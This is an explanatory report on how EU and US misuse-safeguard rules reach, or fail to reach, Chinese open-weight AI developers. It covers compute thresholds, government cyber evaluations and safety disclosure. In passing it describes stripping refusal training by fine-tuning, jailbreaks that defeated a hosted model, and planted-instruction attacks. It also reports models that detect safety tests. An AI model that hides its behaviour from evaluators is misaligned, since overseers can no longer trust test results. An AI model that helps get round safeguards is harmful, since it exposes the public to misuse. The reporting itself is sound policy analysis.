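# Frontier AI developers beyond the reach of misuse-safeguard rules

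## How safeguard rules reach a developer, and how a developer falls outside them

Misuse-safeguard rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. The rules require these companies to examine how people could use their models to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and to make such use harder. The European Union's rules are in the AI Act of 2024. Several US states, including California and New York, have passed their own laws. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute and relies mainly on voluntary testing of frontier models by a government body, the UK AI Security Institute.

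Some frontier developers fall outside the rules. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models kept on servers they control, while their closest Chinese competitors mostly publish their models for anyone to download. A legislator in Brussels or Sacramento who wants to bind a laboratory in Hangzhou has to write a rule that covers it and find a way to enforce that rule.

### Where a safeguard sits

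A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to use the model for serious harm. The developer can build safeguards into the weights, add them to the service through which people use the model, or limit who gets the model.

In refusal training, the developer adjusts the model's weights by training it on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests by itself. Service safeguards run alongside the model on the company's computers. They include filters that read each request and answer and block some of them, logs that let staff spot a customer who keeps asking about pathogens, and bans on that customer's account. The release decision determines who can use the model. The options range from a closed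 trial with a few approved institutions to open weights, which means publishing the weights for anyone to run and alter.

Access to a closed model can always be withdrawn after release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review, access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved US institutions. The order was issued under export controls, which are separate from the safeguard rules. It worked because every user reached the models through Anthropic.

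When users download a model's weights and run them on their own hardware, the developer's filters, logs and bans do not apply. The model keeps its refusal training, but a user can remove it by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a newsletter essay on a DeepSeek release of December 2025, called such guardrails trivial to remove from open weights. It also pointed to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The original has been withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely.

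The developer of an open model can still run safeguards on its own service, but these cover only customers who choose to use that service. The Beijing company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available through its apps and programming interface (API) from 16 July and planned to release the full weights by 27 July, according to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). While K3 was available only through these channels, Moonshot could filter every request and close any account. Once the weights are out, a misuser can run the model without using Moonshot's service.

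The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page requires users to obey applicable law but lists no specific forbidden uses. Its detailed conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the Kimi K3 name. Stricter wording would do little to stop someone who already plans to commit a crime.

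### Why one unbound developer can matter to everyone

When an attacker knows which models lack safeguards, the public's protection from him depends on the least protected model that can help with his attack. Suppose ten companies have models good enough to help. Nine install strong safeguards and the tenth publishes its weights. The attacker will use the tenth company's model, and tightening the rules for the other nine will not hinder him.

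The argument needs two conditions, one of which is comparable capability. The open model only has to be good enough for the harmful task, which may require much less capability than the best model has. If last winter's closed models could already do the task, an open model that matches them is good enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps between four and fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated lags of about six and eight months for two recent Chinese models. If the pattern holds, a dangerous ability that first appears behind an American company's safeguards will be available without them in well under a year.

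The other condition, easy access, is only partly met, even though K3 can be downloaded. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file), which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card says are stored in a four-bit format. At half a byte each, the parameters alone take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. Someone who wants to misuse K3 must therefore rent a cluster of specialised chips or use a hosting company, which may keep logs and ask for a name. Smaller open models are easier to run. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, has about a tenth as many parameters as K3.

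People who doubt the argument point to this friction. Most people with bad intentions have limited skill, money and patience, and each extra step makes some of them give up. The open models are also worse at the hardest tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on export controls and cyber security, reports that K3 completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Little actual harm has been documented, either. Transformer conceded that it knew of few concrete cases of someone using a DeepSeek model to do serious damage, though some cyberattacks had been reported.

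Each of these points is weaker than it looks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the testers in the simulated attack had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker with an ordinary account faces those safeguards, so he must choose between a stronger model that may block him and a weaker one that will not. The thin record of harm dates from December 2025 and concerns a model that Transformer thought was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Moonshot and DeepSeek have since released much stronger ones. Friction works best against casual misusers, but one skilled person can strip the refusals from a model and pass the result on to people who could not have done it themselves.

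How much harm safeguards prevent depends largely on who the misusers are. If most of the expected harm comes from large numbers of opportunists, safeguards at nine companies out of ten prevent much of it. If it comes from a few determined groups with some money, the same safeguards mainly delay it, for roughly as long as the capability gap lasts. The delay can still be useful, since defenders can use those months to patch software or tighten checks on orders of dangerous biological material.

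### The developers at issue and the spread of their models

Four Chinese developers come up often in this subject. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in early 2025 with its V3 and R1 models. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series and is publicly listed. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes Qwen. Tencent, Xiaomi, MiniMax and the food-delivery company Meituan also train large models.

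Gordon (2026) writes in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* that almost all Chinese AI companies release their models under permissive licences, so users anywhere, including the United States, can download and modify them for free and run them on their own machines. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive software licences. Most of these companies also sell API access at prices far below those of American companies. According to Gordon, a million tokens (words or word fragments) of output cost about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable.

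According to Gordon, Chinese models accounted for 57 per cent of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers reach many companies' models through one connection. The National Law Review puts the Chinese share of all tokens on the platform at roughly 61 per cent in mid-2026. The 57 per cent is not a share of all American AI use, because OpenRouter's users have already decided to shop around, often on price, and its figures exclude use under direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic.

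Download counts point the same way but have a different flaw. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public repository for open models, says Chinese models made up 41 per cent of its downloads over a year. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, Chinese models had passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million in March 2026. But The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the repository's own mid-year figures, says that models with fewer than a billion parameters took 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and that no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. Because such small models dominate the count, it is very weak evidence of who is running K3.

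The number of modified copies also shows how widely Chinese models have spread. By March 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Ordinary businesses use Chinese models too. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase says it halved its AI spending partly by moving employees to Kimi and GLM. A government that blocked access to these models would also block it for its own firms.

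### Three ways out of a rule

A developer is out of scope when a rule's own terms exclude it. US state law reserves its heaviest duties for a "large frontier developer", defined by a training-compute threshold and annual revenue above $500 million. Z.ai had revenue of $106 million last year, by Gordon's account, though its market value at times exceeded $127 billion. Its revenue is just over a fifth of the threshold, so it falls outside the category however capable its models may be.

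A developer is beyond enforcement when a rule applies to it but the regulator has no practical way to compel compliance. Moonshot could become an example. The AI Act covers any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the K3 licence excludes no territory. If K3 is large enough to count as a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, Moonshot must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to that category, as Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains. The European Commission could fine Moonshot for failing to comply, but it would have difficulty collecting the fine from a firm in Beijing unless the firm has assets or customers in Europe that it wants to keep.

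The remaining way for a developer to fall outside the rules is to leave the market. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model released in 2024, granted rights everywhere except in the European Union. A developer that does this gives up European users, but it also removes the basis for claiming that it has offered its model in Europe. The model file is still on the internet, and a European who ignores the licence can download it about as easily as a licensed user elsewhere.

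One company can be in different positions under different laws. Z.ai falls outside the heaviest state duties because of its revenue, while the AI Act has no such revenue test. A legislature can bring an out-of-scope developer under a law by redrafting a threshold, but that does nothing about a developer that already ignores the law. A government can influence that developer only if it has leverage over something the developer values, or over the app stores, hosts and business customers through which it reaches the public.

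### Estimating training compute

Both the EU and the US states use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, as a first sorting device. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. The state laws start at 10^26, ten times higher. Developers seldom publish the total, but outsiders can estimate it from two figures that they often do publish:

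C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. The forward pass through the network takes two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four.

The formula counts only active parameters, which matters a great deal for current Chinese models because they use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. K3 has 896 of these parts, called experts, and selects 16 for each token, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active for any one token. Using the total in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of about 27.

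DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model that first made the company well known, falls below the European compute threshold. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A Commission spokesman told Out-Law in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute", and that the threshold should change over time.

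The same calculation works for newer models whose developers have given both figures. The inputs below come from *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) and the K3 model card.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
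| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | Below |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Probably above | Probably below |

Parameter and token counts are not enough to determine whether V4-Pro crosses the European threshold. The estimate puts it about 3 per cent below, but covers only the main training run. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, and trained a single model to reproduce their abilities. If that later training used more than about 3 per cent as much compute as the main run, and the regulator counts it, V4-Pro is over the threshold.

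By the formula, K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion training tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 160 trillion. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens for the much smaller K2. If it trained K3 on 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did V4-Pro, its training used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reaching the American threshold would have taken nearly five times as many tokens, which seems unlikely.

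A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP falls between the two compute thresholds. The EU presumes that it carries systemic risk, but the state laws do not cover it, whatever its developer's revenue. The European rules are a little more flexible than the American ones for models below both thresholds, because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

Chinese developers have a lasting reason to rank low on this scale. They have far less computing power than their American rivals and focus on using it efficiently. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. Efficiency also keeps improving. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its September 2026 base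 model performs about as well as V4-Pro's while activating far fewer parameters, though only DeepSeek ran the tests. DeepSeek may have compensated in part with more training data, so the saving in training compute could be smaller than the saving in parameters. If even part of that compute saving is real, a fixed compute threshold will let through more capable models each year.

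## Independent tests of Chinese open-weight models

A model that falls below a compute threshold is a misuse concern only if it is capable enough to help with a serious attack and does little to stop users from getting that help. CAISI, the US government's testing body, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, examined several Chinese models in 2026. Most of their work concerns hacking, and the public evidence on biological and chemical weapons is much more limited.

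NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. The announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, which uses such findings to argue for restrictions, says that one of the DeepSeek models never refused when CAISI's testers asked for help with hacking and online scams. DeepSeek has since replaced the models it offered then.

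### How far the models trail

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and roughly as capable as GPT-5.

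To get one figure out of nine unlike benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the marking of examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and looks for the values that best fit the record of passes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI expresses ability in points, and a lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

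The gap varied widely by subject. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent and V4 Pro an estimated 32 per cent.

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches American models only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks. It says it fixed its own list in advance, and the list includes non-public tasks, which a developer cannot easily train on.

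CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and pointed to an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap holds steady rather than widening as it does in CAISI's chart. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, a result that a tester trying to belittle DeepSeek would probably not publish. If CAISI makes Chinese models look weaker than they are, the real lag is shorter than eight months and the models matter more for misuse.

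UK AISI found a shorter lag for the same model, though only on hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

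UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into and cross without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a mock company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. Overall, UK AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for the open models it tested in 2025.

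CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are close to the British ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was still well short of the best closed models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tested model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent of the available marks, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 57 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a private evaluation of a self-hosted copy, also reports that the model has strong technical skill, including in writing custom exploits.

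*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent in this round. But K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, in any of the 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The assessment gives no lag in months for K3, and its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

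| Tester, 2026 | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Lag | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 overall | About 8 months | Not tested |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 overall, Opus 4.6 on hacking | About 6 and 4 months | Refused most openly malicious requests, never refused exploit tasks |
| UK AISI, July | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 on short tasks | 5 months | Occasional refusals |
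| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on the range | 4 to 7 months | Little hindrance to testing |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | None given | None given | Did not prevent attempted attacks |

Whether this ability is enough to matter depends on the target. The two institutes conclude from K3's single complete run that the model can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They add that the simulated network has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers built in. On a real network, an attacker who fails nine times in ten risks detection on each attempt.

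Cheaper models let an attacker try more often. UK AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full-length run on the range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro.

The lag also does not reliably predict what comes next. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI has recorded, and the institute says its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump. At a lag of four to seven months, an open model would have matched them between August and November. K3 was still far behind in July, and in December Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently placed Chinese models behind.

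### What the models refuse

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals. CAISI also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI reports that GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks in sessions of up to 300 turns.

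K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. UK AISI found that V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but the refusals did little to hinder the tests.

It is debatable whether a model's willingness to build exploits counts as a failure, since people who defend networks also need to build them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the guardrails on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack. A model that does such work for defenders will also help attackers who hide their motives, but a developer who makes it refuse all such work takes a tool away from defenders.

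CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, as a self-hosting user would, but it tested the American models with the filters that their developers apply for the public. This is the right comparison for an attacker choosing between the models available to him. It does not show whether Z.ai's training makes its model refuse less than Anthropic's training does, because the American results reflect both training and filters. CAISI notes that tests through Z.ai's own service might have produced different results.

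A hosted Chinese service can still be poorly guarded. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models, but the company says that a "risk control system" solves the problem. In late 2025 the project's researchers tested DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running. They report that they jailbroke the model in about five minutes, and that OpenAI closed their accounts after a single prompt of the same kind. The test of K3 probably also involved a hosted copy, since the institutes published the results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

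Good refusal rates can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes such behaviour in work by Neo Research, one of the few independent laboratories that systematically test Chinese models. In a joint report that also recommends measures against Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raises a similar concern about what ordinary evaluations miss.

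### Biology and chemistry

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models did, but far more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI recorded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a useless answer would count the same as a dangerous one.

Evidence of what the models can actually do is older. DeepSeek-R1, which dates from early 2025, scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test on which humans averaged 22.6, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The score also doesn't show whether a would-be attacker could obtain materials and make procedures work in a laboratory.

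Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation with no stake in American policy, has tracked both fields over time, which gives a useful check on CAISI. Its monitoring platform gives models a risk index for hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, an early report from the platform, found that the highest biological index had risen 38 per cent in a year and the highest chemical index 17 per cent. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined. Concordia's measurements therefore also show a difference between American and Chinese models.

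Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that misuse safeguards were improving, and in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models past a key threshold. Both may be true if the models' abilities are growing faster than their refusals are improving. The August figures also followed the launch of a new version of the platform, so a change in measurement may account for part of the rise.

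### How much safety testing the developers publish

Outside tests come after a model's release, when open weights can no longer be recalled. The developer's own tests could delay a release, but outsiders can seldom see them. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, as Baptista reported for Reuters in October in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. Only nine models had a published result by the day of launch.

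A result counted only if it concerned a named model and gave a figure or a substantive conclusion about, for instance, harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, refusals or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company had tested the model for safety did not count. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The other 13 releases without a qualifying result presumably came with some safety information that fell short of the definition.

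According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the 3.6 per cent figure covers 741 product models and 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship's result towards its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its main model, published the result and then released nine smaller variants would score 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages because they name and divide their releases differently. It gave no figure for American developers, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* points out, though the leading ones publish safety reports for some major launches.

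The firm also says that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model together with public tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and loss of control. These tests matter most for serious misuse. Because the count is zero, including small variants in the denominator does not change the result.

The companies may still test their own models. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, though Transformer complained that outsiders could not tell whether it had done so for its December 2025 model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, invited companies to register models for assessment in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. According to ChinAI's summary, the academy's second-quarter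 tests of AI agents found content largely under control but high rates of harmful behaviour elsewhere.

Reporting through state channels can also reduce what the public learns. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville cites this in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* as an example of how much Chinese laboratories' disclosures depend on the government. He also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to disclose incidents publicly.

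Other assessments of the companies are less one-sided than the count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which outside reviewers grade AI companies, had no Chinese company in its top three, but the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, such as content labels and incident reports. Z.ai had also begun to share more about how it assesses risk. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the safety frameworks of the big American companies "have weak teeth".

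### Chinese origin or open weights

CAISI's tests of misuse compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, so a gap between the two groups could come from the country or from the openness. An American open-weight model is a better guide to the effect of openness. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss model in July 2025 for more safety work, and trained a copy to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI decided that the model added no substantial danger and released it. Others then made hundreds of copies with the refusals removed, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

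So an American developer that tested carefully could not make its safeguards last either. It also could not ban and report people who misuse a downloaded copy. Anthropic did this to customers who had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, according to CBS News. The China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who runs the server. That may reassure an American company that worries about its data and hosts a Chinese model itself, but a criminal who hosts the model also controls the server.

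In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models and better resisted attackers' attempts to take control of it through planted instructions. All of these models have open weights, so the developers' choices must account for some of the difference in how the models behave before anyone alters them.

Results from the security firm Gray Swan, which compared models late in 2026, do not divide by country either. In its test of planted instructions, attacks succeeded most often against an open model from the American company Nvidia, compromising it 94.3 per cent of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan develops benchmarks with Nvidia, so it had no obvious reason to mark the model down. But the test concerns attacks on a model's user, so it is only indirect evidence about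 users who want to do harm themselves.

Chinese developers do differ in what they publish before release. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba put out open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Chinese law may be part of the reason. As SemiAnalysis reads it, the law's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess what a frontier model can do.

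That habit may be changing. The software blogger Simon Willison reported in November 2026 that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.4 through a paid coding plan and said it would publish the weights after "necessary safety hardening". Hardening could make the model refuse more of the requests that CAISI's testers gave GLM-5.2, at least until someone removes the refusals, as happened with gpt-oss.

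## The EU AI Act and Chinese open-weight developers

CAISI and UK AISI can measure how well a Chinese model resists misuse but cannot make its developer improve that resistance. The European Commission has wider powers over models that companies offer in the EU. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 anyone in Europe can download, is a useful test of how far those powers extend.

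### How an upload brings a developer under the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, including providers in third countries, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and released it under its own name. Being based in China therefore does not exempt Moonshot, and the Act applies to it if it has placed K3 on the Union market.

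A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, "whether for payment or free of charge", as the law firm Freshfields puts it. Giving the weights away does not take Moonshot outside this definition, because the free download is part of a business. Moonshot sells access to the same model, and its licence requires large companies that resell such access to sign a separate agreement.

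In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines explaining how it reads the definition. *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists uploading a model to a public repository for direct download in the Union among the examples. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the repository that stores the file. The Act also has duties for importers and distributors, but Freshfields notes that these cover only AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, so Hugging Face has no such duties for the K3 file.

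Moonshot could still contest the point. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and Clifford Chance says that each case needs its own assessment in light of the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law. Under the handbook, an online offer counts as an offer in the Union if the seller aims it at customers there. Moonshot could argue that it released K3 to the whole world on an American website and did not target Europe. That would be hard to maintain if Moonshot also sold API access to European businesses. Explicitly excluding the EU would help its case, but the K3 licence does not do so.

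The missing exclusion also matters for other companies' products. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and a customer builds it into a product for sale in the EU, the developer normally remains the model's provider unless it has clearly ruled out such use. Moonshot could therefore be responsible under the Act for a Kimi model inside an American coding tool sold in the EU, even if Moonshot had no European customers.

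### Which Chinese models carry systemic risk

As a rough test, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Every Chinese model with an estimate in the earlier compute table is estimated to have used at least 25 times that much compute. The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and models that the Commission designates as equivalent.

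The presumption depends on developers calculating their own training compute. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Out-Law points out that, under the Act's recitals, developers should know in advance, because they have to plan and reserve the computing power for a large training run. Moonshot knows how many tokens it used for K3, which outsiders can only guess. If the earlier estimate of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP is roughly right, Moonshot was required to notify the Commission.

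Moonshot could then argue that K3 is an exception and poses no systemic risk, citing evidence such as benchmark results. K3's one complete run through UK AISI's simulated company network would count against it. Moonshot's duties would stay in force while the Commission considered the argument, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is harder to classify because the earlier estimate puts its main training run just short of the threshold. Its status depends on how the Commission treats the later training, which used distillation, where a "student" model learns from the outputs of one or more "teachers", here DeepSeek's specialist versions. According to *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the guidelines do not count compute spent on training a teacher towards the student's total. DeepSeek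 could therefore leave out the specialists' training and count only the final step. Slaughter and May warns that student models can acquire much of their teachers' ability while staying below the threshold, and the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy".

Designation is meant to cover such models. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions scalability and access to tools. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Commission to a risky model. Out-Law wrote in 2025 that the Commission was highly likely to consider a mainstream product like DeepSeek's for designation, whatever its training compute. UK AISI's finding that V4-Pro was only five months behind an American model on short hacking tasks would be relevant evidence.

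The drawback of designation is that it is slow, because the Commission has to make its case for each model separately, whereas a compute threshold applies automatically to the next model. About five months after CAISI tested V4-Pro, DeepSeek reported a base model with similar performance to V4-Pro's.

### What an open licence exempts

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) waives the first two requirements for models under a free and open-source licence, and Article 54 exempts their providers from appointing an EU representative. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

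The exemption depends on the licence as well as on publishing the weights. Clifford Chance explains that the licence must allow free access, use, modification and redistribution. A licence does not qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for specific uses or extra permission above a certain number of users. On the Commission's reading, Moonshot's K3 probably fails this test, regardless of its training compute, because Moonshot sets a condition for large resellers. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has a better claim because the MIT licence contains no such condition.

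The exemption disappears once a model carries systemic risk. Chinese developers may misjudge when this happens if they follow the lawyer Zhang Ying's August 2026 commentary in Huxiu, which equates the threshold of 10^25 FLOP with roughly 70 billion parameters. A model with 70 billion active parameters reaches the threshold only after about 24 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has several times 70 billion parameters in total, but its estimated training compute is only a quarter of the threshold.

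### Duties above the threshold

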